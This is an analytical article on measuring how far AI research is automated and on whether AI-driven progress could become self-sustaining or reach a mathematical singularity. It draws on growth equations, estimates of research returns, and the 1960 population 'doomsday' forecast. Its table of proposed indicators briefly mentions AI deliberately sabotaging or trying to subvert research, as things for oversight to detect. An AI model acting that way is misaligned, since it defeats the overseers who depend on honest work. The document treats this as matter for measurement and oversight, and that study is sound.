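A finer breakdown would help show which tasks those are. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides the research at a leading AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. The idea comes from economists, who usually track automation by breaking jobs down into tasks. With such a list, a company could report, for example, that Claude led most of the debugging and almost none of the planning, which would be more informative than a single percentage. Epoch presents its list as a first attempt, and the ratings are its own judgements.

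### Fourteen possible indicators

*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Chan and colleagues, proposes 14 indicators of how automated AI R&D is, how automation affects the pace of progress, and whether people can still oversee the work.

| Source of the data | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's performance on research tasks; AI alone compared with people alone and with mixed teams; how often oversight catches deliberate sabotage; tests for misaligned behaviour; yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency |
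| Surveys | Staff's use of AI and their estimates of how much it helps; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
| Daily operations | How researchers divide their time; defects in AI's work under different levels of oversight; incidents in which AI tries to subvert research |
| The organisation | Number of researchers and spread of their performance; division of computing power; computing's share of research spending; what AI may do without human approval |

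Comparing mixed teams of researchers and AI with AI working alone comes closest to testing whether AI could replace researchers. As in chess, it would show whether people still add anything. The comparison is expensive because it needs skilled researchers, and the result depends on which tasks the experimenters choose. Mixed teams have the advantage on long, vague problems, while AI alone has it on clear problems that agents can divide among themselves.

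Other indicators concern whether a company has handed the work over to AI. A list of what AI may do without approval would show, for instance, whether an agent could start a large training run by itself. A company could forbid a model to choose training runs even if it were capable of doing so, and people would still be doing that work. How AI contributes to high-stakes decisions would also be more informative than the share of code it writes, because coding skill doesn't cover those decisions.

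Spending and staff numbers are easier to collect but harder to interpret. If AI replaces researchers, computing's share of research spending should rise, but it would also rise if a company trained larger models. A falling number of researchers would suggest automation, but the leading companies are growing so fast that they might hire more researchers even as AI does a larger share of the work. Gains in algorithmic efficiency measure progress directly, but they don't show whether people or AI found the improvements.

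Companies have started to publish some of this. In November 2026, OpenAI reported how much its staff use agents, what the agents cost relative to human labour, how researchers spend their time and how many experiments they run. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to Anthropic's internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

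## When AI-driven progress becomes self-sustaining

In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development. If that share reached 100% and people did none of the research, AI progress might keep speeding up, with each improvement coming sooner than the last. It might also jump to a faster pace and then gradually slow down, because AI, like people, would use up the easy improvements. AI would be doing all the work in both cases, so the degree of automation alone can't determine which happens.

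Self-sustaining acceleration means AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. Rapid progress alone doesn't qualify, because AI companies have also been adding people and chips rapidly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that staff at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year.

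### More researchers against harder ideas

In their paper on the intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues describe AI progress with an equation that economists use for innovation in general:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ is the return to added labour. If λ is 0.5, a company needs four times as many researchers to make progress twice as fast. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality:

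growth rate = E^λ / A^β

If a fixed number of people do the research, E stays constant while A rises, so growth slows. A company can prevent this only by hiring more researchers.

Under full automation, better software also provides more research labour. When a model becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many copies of it. The simplest assumption is therefore that E = kA, where k is a constant, and substituting this into the equation gives

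growth rate = (kA)^λ / A^β = k^λ A^(λ−β)

A 1% improvement in software now raises the growth rate by about λ% by adding research labour, and lowers it by about β% by making new ideas harder to find. Growth accelerates only if λ is greater than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1. The table illustrates this for β = 1, assuming software quality takes six months to double for the first time.

| λ | r | First doubling | Tenth doubling |
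|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 6 months | 21 months |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 6 months | 1.7 months |

In every row, AI does all the research and keeps producing better AI. Good's premise that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines is therefore true in all three, but progress accelerates only when λ is 1.2. His conclusion that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow also requires r to be above 1, which depends on facts about research that no argument about intelligence can establish. Cunningham and colleagues make the same objection.

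Full automation could still have dramatic effects if r were below 1. Suppose λ is 0.7, β is 1, and software quality had been doubling every 4.5 months. Suppose also that replacing thousands of researchers with millions of AI copies immediately made progress ten times faster. Growth would then slow steadily, but software quality would double 11 times in about 19 months before the pace fell back to its old level. Those doublings would have taken more than four years at the old pace. Chan and colleagues treat self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for a software-driven intelligence explosion, but a large enough jump could compress years of progress without it.

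### Estimates of r

To show how fast progress might accelerate, Chan and colleagues use Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates from past progress in three subfields of AI. Averaged across the subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each takes about 76% as long as the one before.

The first doubling of training efficiency takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate for software improvements alone. The next eight take about 3.4, 2.6, 2.0, 1.5, 1.1, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 months. After one year, progress is only about three times as fast as at the start, but after all nine doublings, at about 17 months, it is more than ten times as fast. By then, a year's worth of progress at the original pace takes about five weeks.

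The 17-month figure depends on an unusually high λ of 1.40, at which doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) instead takes λ to be at most 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. If λ and β were both half as large, their ratio r would still be 1.39, so progress would still accelerate. But the tenfold speedup would take about 32 months, because the pace of acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β.

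Whether r is above 1 is also uncertain. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Their 90% credible intervals run from 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, from 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, and from 0.38 to 2.71 for the third subfield. The last two intervals include values below 1, at which fully automated research would slow down. Tadepalli also cites a lower estimate, 0.83, from computer chess.

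Tadepalli's own estimate of r is the ratio of two growth rates. The efficiency of AI software has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and research staff at leading companies about 2.4-fold. As continuous rates, these are 0.92 and 0.86, which gives an r of 1.07. The 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so this method doesn't settle whether r is above 1 either.

These estimates may be too high, mainly because companies were adding computing power throughout the period, and some software improvements help mostly at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when a company trains with a lot of computing power but much smaller ones when it trains with little. In one study that Tadepalli uses, innovations between 2012 and 2023 made training about 6,930 times more efficient, but changes whose benefits depend on scale accounted for a factor of 2,700. The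 rest made training only about 2.6 times more efficient in 11 years. If only those improvements counted, Tadepalli's method would put r at about 0.1. That figure is too low, because a company that stopped buying chips would still have the ones it owned and could look for improvements that work at that scale.

Other problems could make the estimates too low. Most leave out progress made after a model's main training, such as further training or better tools. The assumption that E = kA also treats a more capable model as equivalent to more copies of a weaker one. As Tadepalli points out, this implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace one brilliant researcher, gains in capability add more research labour than the equation implies.

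Two further problems could bias the results in either direction. Most estimates measure how efficiently companies train models, but the number of automated researchers depends on how efficiently the finished models run. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting people who published in each subfield, which leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose work helped. Even if r is above 1 today, it must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits, though nobody knows how far away those limits are.

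### Adding up the feedback

The condition on r applies only when AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues give a condition that also covers cases where AI does only part of it. Their condition uses elasticities, which measure the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%.

Improvements in algorithmic efficiency affect the search for further improvements along two paths. The direct path usually slows the search, because the easiest ideas get used up. Improvements also make AI more capable, so it contributes more to research. The strength of each path is the product of the elasticities along it, and progress becomes self-sustaining when the strengths add up to more than 1. A 1% rise in efficiency then raises the speed of improvement by more than 1%, so the growth rate rises too.

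Under full automation, the direct path has a strength of 1 − β and the path through AI research has a strength of λ. They add up to more than 1 only if λ is greater than β, which is the same as the condition on r. With λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the sum is 1.39. If AI does only part of the research, so that a 1% improvement in software adds 0.5% to research labour instead of 1%, the strength of the second path falls to 0.70, the sum falls to 0.69, and progress slows down. To keep progress from slowing with these values of λ and β, each 1% improvement in software would have to add at least 0.72% to research labour.

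Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual threshold using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts AI models on a single scale of ability. One point on this index is a small step, equal to the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. They reason as follows:

1. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so a 1% increase in research effort eventually yields about a 1% increase in efficiency.
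2. Across past models, a 1% increase in efficiency goes with about 0.065 points on the index, so one point takes an increase of about 15%.
3. For progress to sustain itself, each point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 15%.

By this standard, Anthropic would have crossed the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

The actual productivity gain is an estimated 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster, but Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain. Spread evenly over 16 points, that is a factor of 4^(1/16), or about 1.09, per point. A gain of 15% per point would have made the staff more than nine times as productive.

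Staff probably overestimated their gain. If they were only twice as productive, the result would be about 4% per point. The fourfold figure also covers only people's productivity, and research depends on chips too. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. If people contribute a third of research effort, even a true fourfold gain would raise total effort by only about 3% per point.

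However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. If the first eight points added nothing and the last eight produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent figure would be about 19%, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to have grown, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Models stronger than Opus 4.8 have also come out since.

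The 15% threshold is uncertain too. In one cited estimate, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research inputs still tripled each year, the threshold would then fall to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. Faster growth in inputs would raise the threshold instead, and OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The comparison between 9% and 15% is therefore weak evidence that progress was not yet self-sustaining, and it doesn't rule out that the latest models have crossed the threshold.

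### What could hold research back

The strength of the feedback can also change. If research runs short of something that AI can't supply, each improvement in AI contributes less than the last, and acceleration stops.

Computing power for experiments is probably the most important such constraint. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and about 10% to train the models it released. More AI researchers would produce more ideas, but the company would still need chips to test them.

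More efficient software doesn't necessarily let a company run more experiments. Suppose a company has enough computing power for 100 experiments a month, each using 1% as much as a full training run. If its software becomes twice as efficient, those experiments need half the computing power, so it can run 200. But the same chips can now also train a model that would previously have needed twice as much computing power. If experiments are informative only at about 1% of the scale of the full training run, they must double in scale too, and the company can still run only 100, however many AI researchers it has.

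Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily research labour can replace experiments, using changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing power. Chan and colleagues report that the limited data suggest a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Tadepalli notes that the estimates range from no substitution to easy substitution, and Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

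It is unclear whether experiments must grow in this way. Small experiments can miss effects that appear only in large models, but researchers already predict some features of large models from very small ones, and AI might improve those predictions. An AI company could find out more by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest the cheaper method of asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

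Running the AI researchers also takes computing power, but OpenAI already has enough for millions of them. Chan and colleagues estimate that the company can generate about 10^13 tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 to do a researcher's daily work. That is enough for about 20 million automated researchers, although the true number could be ten times higher or lower. A shortage of experiments is therefore likely to hold research back long before a shortage of automated researchers does.

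Better algorithms may also need more computing power to be of much use. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which an algorithm helps only up to the scale of a company's training runs. In that case, if the company stopped buying chips, its models would soon stop improving, however good its algorithms became. Adding chips in large numbers takes years, and local opposition to data centres can delay it further. Such opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

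The evidence on data is more mixed. Text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028, and people may struggle to produce useful examples for models that are better than they are. But models can learn from their own attempts when these can be checked quickly and automatically, as in coding. Much of AI research can be checked this way too, since an agent can change a training program and measure whether the model learns faster. A shortage of data is therefore more likely to limit AI's progress in other fields than in AI research.

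This could lead to what Cunningham and colleagues call a narrow acceleration, in which AI keeps getting better at improving algorithms but not at most other work. Such an acceleration would meet the conditions for self-sustaining progress but not Vinge's definition, which requires AI to be superhuman in general. It might not stay narrow, because the AI might find an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, which could help in almost every field.

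### Tasks that only people can do

Even with unlimited AI labour, the tasks that only people can do limit total research. The limit depends on the share of tasks AI can do and on the elasticity of substitution, σ, here between research tasks. The table uses Tadepalli's formula to show a research team's maximum output as a multiple of its output without AI.

| Share of tasks AI can do | No substitution (σ = 0) | Some substitution (σ = 0.61) |
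|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 6 |
| 90% | 10 | 370 |
| 99% | 100 | 134,000 |

The figures for σ = 0 follow Amdahl's law. The value of 0.61 comes from Epoch AI's model of the economic effects of automation, and Tadepalli considers anything from 0 to 0.83 plausible. At 90% automation, the same AI could therefore raise research output tenfold or several hundredfold, depending on σ, which nobody has measured well.

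The limit is finite in every row, so progress can't accelerate for long at a fixed level of automation. In Tadepalli's model, progress can sustain itself even though AI never does quite all the research. For that to happen, the share of tasks that only people can do must shrink fast enough to keep raising the limit, and AI must become efficient fast enough to supply the labour. Efficiency matters because if a company has enough chips for 1,000 automated researchers, automating another type of task only spreads the same 1,000 over more work.

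Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate how fast the human share of research work shrinks, assuming that AI can do every research task shorter than a certain length. Under this assumption, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. The assumption is generous because some short tasks, such as deciding whether an idea is worth testing, may depend on judgement that models lack.

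Each condition requires a number, like r, to exceed 1. The central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, varying the inputs over the range of published evidence. Progress met both conditions in 49% of them, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80%. By these estimates, how fast AI gets cheaper to run matters more than how fast it learns to do new research tasks.

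Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion, partly because the data are noisy and come from different periods. The model also leaves out experiments, which makes it too favourable to an explosion. But it would count an AI that chose research directions better than any person only as a more efficient worker, which makes it less favourable to an explosion.

AI might also help with only some kinds of improvement. If two processes each use half the computation needed to train a model, and AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient, the total falls by almost half. It can hardly fall further, however much more AI improves that process. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. It could look like the start of an intelligence explosion until the easy gains ran out.

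### When software and hardware improve together

AI-driven progress in software and hardware together may sustain itself even if progress in either alone would not. Better AI can help design better chips, and better chips allow companies to train and run better AI. Suppose that a 1% improvement in software makes software progress 0.6% faster and hardware progress 0.5% faster, and that a 1% improvement in hardware makes hardware progress 0.6% faster and software progress 0.5% faster. If only software improves by 1%, software progress speeds up by 0.6%, which is less than the 1% needed to keep its growth rate from falling. If both improve by 1%, progress in each speeds up by 1.1%, and both growth rates rise.

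In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues apply this reasoning to the whole economy. In their model, AI contributes to software research, hardware research and the production of everything else, and part of the extra output pays for more computing power. They find that growth would become explosive if AI did 13% of the tasks in every sector. At 8%, the long-run growth rate would be twice what it would be without AI.

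Hardware is especially important in this model because chip research has historically run into diminishing returns more slowly than research in other fields. Automating a task in hardware research therefore contributes about ten times as much toward explosive growth as automating a task in ordinary production. AI already does far more than 13% of the research work at Anthropic, but Cunningham and colleagues note that its measured contribution to the wider economy is still small, so the 13% threshold for all sectors is still some way off.

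The threshold is low mainly because Davidson and colleagues leave out bottlenecks. Their calculation in effect sets σ to 1, which means that adding AI labour can make up for a shortage of human work without limit. They think bottlenecks are important, and that AI labour would add less and less as it became more plentiful. They also show that AI could overcome this by taking over new tasks fast enough, which agrees with Tadepalli's result for AI research. The 13% figure shows that partial automation could be enough in principle, but it is a poor guide to how much would be needed in practice.

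Crossing the threshold may not change much at first. Davidson and colleagues find that growth could take many decades to become extreme if the feedback were only slightly above the threshold. In another rough calculation, which ignores bottlenecks, fully automating software research and automating a little of the work elsewhere leads to a mathematical singularity within six years. Years of manufacturing and construction slow the hardware loop, and adding AI researchers can't easily shorten them.

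### A critical number for AI research

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, expresses the balance between feedback and harder ideas as a reproduction number, much like the one for an infectious disease. An epidemic grows when each case causes more than one new case. In the same way, AI research amplifies itself when each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size. This is close to Yudkowsky's strong claim about an intelligence explosion, but Burtsev turns it into a quantity that companies could try to measure:

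critical number = (possible gain in research productivity × share that takes effect) / rate at which progress gets harder

The share of an AI's proposals that takes effect depends on every step between the proposal and a better model. If proposals fail their tests or wait months for review, the share is low even if the AI works without supervision. The share can be high even if people still do much of the work, as long as they check and use good proposals quickly. A company could therefore cross the threshold without fully automating its research, and full automation would not guarantee crossing it.

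In one of Burtsev's scenarios, the possible gain is 3, half of it takes effect at first, and the rate at which progress gets harder starts at 2, so the critical number is 0.75. As AI improves, almost all of the gain takes effect and the number rises slightly above 1. Progress then gets even harder, and the number drops below 1 again before AI reaches general human ability. Burtsev chose these values for illustration, and his baseline without feedback, which reaches that level only in 2050, looks very slow compared with current forecasts, so the relative effects are more informative. Even this brief and weak amplification cuts the wait for general human ability from 24 years to about 13. In another scenario, the number never reaches 1, but feedback still shortens the wait to about 21 years.

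Fast progress is therefore poor evidence that AI research has crossed the threshold. A company that doubles its staff and chips will usually make faster progress, but in Burtsev's basic model its critical number stays the same. A company could also cross the threshold and see almost no difference for a while, especially if each improvement took a long time to reach the next model. Because companies learn from each other's papers, software and former employees, several could cross the threshold together even if none had crossed it alone, and a study of a single company could miss this.

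## When acceleration becomes a mathematical singularity

In Chan and colleagues' example of a software-driven intelligence explosion, software quality first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes only about 76% as long as the one before. The first nine doublings take about 17 months, and all the later ones, however many, add less than two months more. The whole series takes 4.5 / (1 − 0.763), or 19 months. Mathematically, software would therefore pass every finite level of quality within 19 months, which is a finite-time singularity, the strictest meaning of "singularity". Progress can also keep accelerating forever without reaching a singularity, and Ord works out what determines whether it reaches one.

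### Curves that reach infinity

The equation for fully automated research has the form

dA/dt = kA^q

where A is the quality of AI, k is a constant, and q equals 1 + λ − β. (Ord writes r for this exponent, which is a different quantity from the ratio λ/β.) If q is 1, A grows exponentially. If q is above 1, the solution is

A(t) = A₀ / (1 − t/t\*)^(1/(q−1)), where t\* = 1 / ((q − 1) k A₀^(q−1))

and A₀ is the starting level. As t approaches t\*, the denominator shrinks to zero and A passes every finite level. For example, if q is 2 and both k and A₀ are 1, A equals 1/(1 − t). It reaches 2 at t = 0.5, 4 at t = 0.75 and 8 at t = 0.875, and it has no finite value at t = 1.

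The date t\* can be far away even when q is above 1. If the first doubling takes six months and q is 1.001, t\* is about 720 years away, and for most of that time the curve would look like ordinary exponential growth.

Real feedback need not follow a power of A, so Ord considers any rule dA/dt = f(A) in which f is always positive. Gaining a small amount dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times gives the time that A needs to reach infinity:

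t\* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to ∞

The curve has a singularity only if this integral is finite, which Ord calls the blow-up condition. If f(A) is A² and A starts at 1, the integral is 1. If f(A) is A, the integral is infinite, because every tenfold increase takes the same time and there are infinitely many of them.

The rule f(A) = A log A falls between these two. The time to reach a level A rises with log(log A), which grows very slowly but without limit. If A starts at 10, it is about 10^2.7 after one unit of time, 10^7.4 after two, 10^20 after three and 10^55 after four. A eventually exceeds any exponential but remains finite at all times.

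| dA/dt in proportion to | A grows roughly like | Infinite at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|
| √A | t² | No |
| A | e^t | No |
| A log A | e^(e^t) | No |
| A (log A)² | e^(1/(t\*−t)) | Yes |
| A² | 1/(t\*−t) | Yes |

AI research could follow the A log A rule if the number of AI researchers rose in proportion to A and they learned a little from one another, so that each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of their number. Kurzweil argued for this rule in 2003, partly because he couldn't see how a finite world could hold infinite knowledge. Ord considers the range of rules between exponential and singular growth narrow, since a small change in how fast ideas get harder to find would push research out of that range. The range is much wider if the equations include the time each improvement takes.

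### The time each round takes

The equations above treat feedback as instant, so a slightly better AI immediately does slightly better research. In practice, the AI has to finish an improvement and put it to use before the next round of research can benefit, and the time this takes is the generation time. Feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker has a similar delay. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. Steps that short hardly matter, but a round of AI research can take months or years.

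Ord proves that growth in rounds has a singularity exactly when A grows past every finite level and the times of all the rounds, T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + …, add up to a finite total. When both conditions hold, infinitely many rounds finish by a fixed date, so A has passed every finite level by then. If the total time is infinite, only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date, and since each adds a finite amount, A is still finite on that date.

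Exceeding one condition can't make up for missing the other. Suppose the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on, and each round multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 2, A reaches 8, then 2,048, then a number with 620 digits, all in under two years. But the total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, has no upper limit, so there is no singularity. Now suppose the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. After 19 years and a billion rounds, A has gained only about 21. But A still has no upper limit, and the times have a finite sum, so A reaches infinity after about 101 years.

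The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave a more realistic example in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI takes over the research behind this. The AI runs on those computers, so each doubling in speed halves the time it needs to achieve the next. The rounds take

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

and computers become infinitely fast at the end of the fourth year. The trouble lies in the late rounds. After ten doublings, computers are 1,024 times as fast as at the start, and the AI has about 17 hours to design, manufacture and install the next generation of chips.

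If no round can take less than one month, Solomonoff's singularity disappears. The first five rounds still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. The sixth, which would have taken about three weeks, takes a month, and so does every later round. At the end of the fourth year, computers are 64 times as fast as at the start. From then on their speed doubles every month, or grows 4,096-fold a year, but it never becomes infinite. Larger gains in each round would make the growth faster, but A would still be finite on every date.

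Doubling times can hide this limit. Suppose every round takes a month, and successive rounds multiply A by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The average doubling time is a month in the first round, then half a month, a quarter and an eighth. Someone who plotted only the doubling times would see Solomonoff's pattern and predict that A would become infinite at the end of the second month, although it could not do so in two rounds.

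### What instant code leaves in a round

Suppose an AI company needs six months to produce a better model: two for writing code, one for experiments and three for the full training run. If the code could be written instantly, the total would fall to four months. For a singularity, the time needed for experiments, the training run and any decisions by people about whether to use the new model would also have to shrink towards zero.

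Better AI could shorten some of these steps. It might find ways to train an equally good model in less time, and the next model could then do the same. Ord expects the steps to reach some minimum length, because each kind of improvement seems to need a certain amount of time. A new method of making chips can take decades, and a better training process takes months. An AI can redesign the software tools around a model in seconds, but if the model itself stays the same, it will soon run out of useful changes.

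*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves that a delay that never shrinks prevents a singularity, even when r is well above 1. The proof uses the equation for automated research but assumes that the labour available today depends on how good AI was some fixed time ago, because companies need time to put improvements to use. With r at 1.39 and a delay of three months, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. That is far faster than exponential growth, but A never reaches infinity. The proof doesn't cover a system with a second, instantaneous form of feedback, though it is hard to think of an improvement to AI that takes no time.

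This result makes the strict meaning of "singularity" a poor guide to what matters. If a person had to spend one minute approving each new model, a finite-time singularity would be impossible. But if the rest of the round took no time and each round doubled A, A would still grow by a factor of about a billion billion in an hour. Requiring human approval could therefore rule out a singularity in the strict sense without giving people any useful control over the process.

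### Infinity in a model and in the world

Ord doubts that anyone who works on these equations expects a real quantity to become infinite. Chan and colleagues, whose figures give the 19 months, treat the infinity as the point where their model stops applying. Physicists often read singularities similarly, as signs that some effect missing from the equations must take over before that point. Such a curve can still describe much of an acceleration well, just as an exponential curve can describe a growing population before it runs short of food.

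Ord expects progress to pass through several phases if a minimum generation time is the first limit that AI research meets. Progress starts at its human pace and speeds up as AI takes over more of the work and shortens each generation. Once generations can get no shorter, progress continues at a fast but steady exponential rate. Eventually AI approaches a ceiling and progress slows. The ceiling could be physical, but it could also be much lower, for example if the available data don't contain what AI needs to learn.

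None of these phases includes a singularity, but the middle ones could transform the world. If AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace. That would be an intelligence explosion by the usual definition. The mathematical definition is therefore too strict, because it excludes this case, and too loose, because it includes a curve with q at 1.001 that takes 720 years to reach infinity.

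Defining the threshold as a mathematical singularity does have one advantage over definitions based on the shape of growth. A singularity appears whether one measures a quantity or its logarithm, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit. That choice of measure can affect whether AI progress counts as exponential.

Other changes of measure can determine whether a singularity appears. Suppose an AI programmer makes fewer and fewer mistakes until, on a certain date, it stops making any. The average time between its failures goes to infinity on that date, while its success rate only rises to 100%. METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like the time between failures. According to Ord, an infinite time horizon would mean a model was perfectly reliable at the kinds of tasks in the benchmark, however long they were. The model could still be poor at learning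 from experience or having original ideas. Fully automated programming could therefore produce an infinity on a chart of AI progress without producing unlimited intelligence.

### The forecast for 13 November 2026

The best-known date for a finite-time singularity passed three weeks ago. In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, wrote in *Science* that the human population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The Slovenian news report *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026* notes that they allowed a margin of about five years. DeGeurin's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) puts the actual population this autumn at about 8.3 billion.

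The forecast rested on a feedback loop much like the one in AI research. Crowding slows the growth of most animal populations, but the three researchers suggested that a larger human population might grow faster because people can communicate and solve problems together. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the previous 2,000 years. The curve has almost the same form as the solution for q = 2, in which the growth rate rises in proportion to the population.

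On such a curve, each doubling takes half the remaining time. In November 1960, 66 years remained, so the next doubling was due in late 1993 and the one after that around 2010. The forecast was close to the true population until about 1993, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), so it held for roughly one doubling. It was soon far too high, putting the population at more than 25 billion by 2020, as Newkey-Burden (2026) notes in *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday*.

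The forecast failed mainly because people began to have fewer children. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, quoted in the Slovenian report, points out that the population growth rate peaked in the early 1960s, so the forecast stopped being right almost as soon as it appeared. The error took decades to become visible in the total population, and as late as 1987 Umpleby published an article in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

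The population could never have become infinite, because pregnancy sets a minimum generation time. Newkey-Burden reports the objection that a population can't double in less than nine months, and the curve would have required this from May 2025 onwards. But the forecast had gone wrong long before then. AI research could also leave an accelerating curve while its generation time was still falling, if ideas became harder to find or companies chose to slow down.

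Von Foerster may not have meant the date seriously. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, recalls discussing the paper with him and describes it as a tongue-in-cheek argument that people should control population growth before the planet's limits did. The three researchers recommended halving the birth rate, which is roughly what happened. Textbooks repeated the equation for decades, usually taking it at face value.

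Von Foerster's group made this mistake even though the long-run pattern they saw was real, because a good fit to past data couldn't show whether the cause of the pattern would last. Yakovenko, a physicist, has repeated the exercise with data up to 2023 and finds that the growth that began around 1700 points to a singularity in 2030.

### How late an observer could tell

Someone watching for an intelligence explosion would have a few years of data instead of 2,000. Li and colleagues ask how soon they could distinguish acceleration from steady exponential growth. In their version of the model, improvements arrive at random times. Each one multiplies the quality of AI by the same factor and makes the next one likely to arrive sooner. Li and colleagues use the same λ, β and initial pace as Chan and colleagues.

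The observer in the test has advantages that no real observer has. They see every improvement as it arrives, know how fast improvements came at the start, and know exactly how strong the acceleration would be if it existed. They wait for a fixed number of improvements and then decide once whether progress is accelerating. The table shows how many improvements they need to keep the chance of error at or below 5%, and how much time then remains before the process reaches infinity.

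| Gain from each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time before the decision | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

If progress comes in doublings, the observer can't be confident until about month 17, when AI is already improving more than ten times as fast as at the start. One improvement may arrive early by chance, so the observer needs a series of them to see a trend. If the improvements are smaller, the observer needs more of them but less total progress. For example, when each has an eighth of the effect on the pace, the observer needs only about four times as many, and can decide after about half as much total progress (measured in doublings).

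Real observers would probably do worse. They see finished models, papers and partial records, and it isn't clear what should count as one improvement. They don't know when an acceleration might begin, and if they ran the test again after every improvement, they would raise more false alarms. They might need about 1.6 times as many improvements just because they don't know the initial pace, though Li and colleagues haven't proved this figure. But people inside a company might notice an acceleration sooner, because they have information that the model leaves out, such as how much of the research AI is doing.

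Even an observer who knew for certain that progress was accelerating couldn't predict the date of the singularity well. If improvements come in doublings, the time to infinity averages 19 months, with a 90% range from about 10 to 32 months. The uncertainty shrinks in months as the date approaches, but it stays just as large relative to the time remaining. A government that needs twelve months to prepare and wants a 95% chance of finishing in time has to start while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. In this example the doubling time starts at 4.5 months, so even a government that began preparing immediately would have less than a 95% chance of finishing in time.

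These results concern whether progress is accelerating, which is an easier question than whether it will reach a singularity. If an AI measure grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, growth would speed up forever but the measure would never reach infinity. Ord argues that measurements over a limited period can't confirm or rule out a singularity unless one assumes a particular shape for the curve, because whether a singularity occurs depends on the whole curve, including levels of AI that nobody has reached.

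Generation time is easier to observe, and Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report it, especially for a model's main training and the reinforcement learning that follows. If generation time kept falling, a singularity would remain possible but unproven. If it stopped falling while models continued to improve, that would be evidence that it had reached a minimum.

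## Measured acceleration and claims that the singularity has begun

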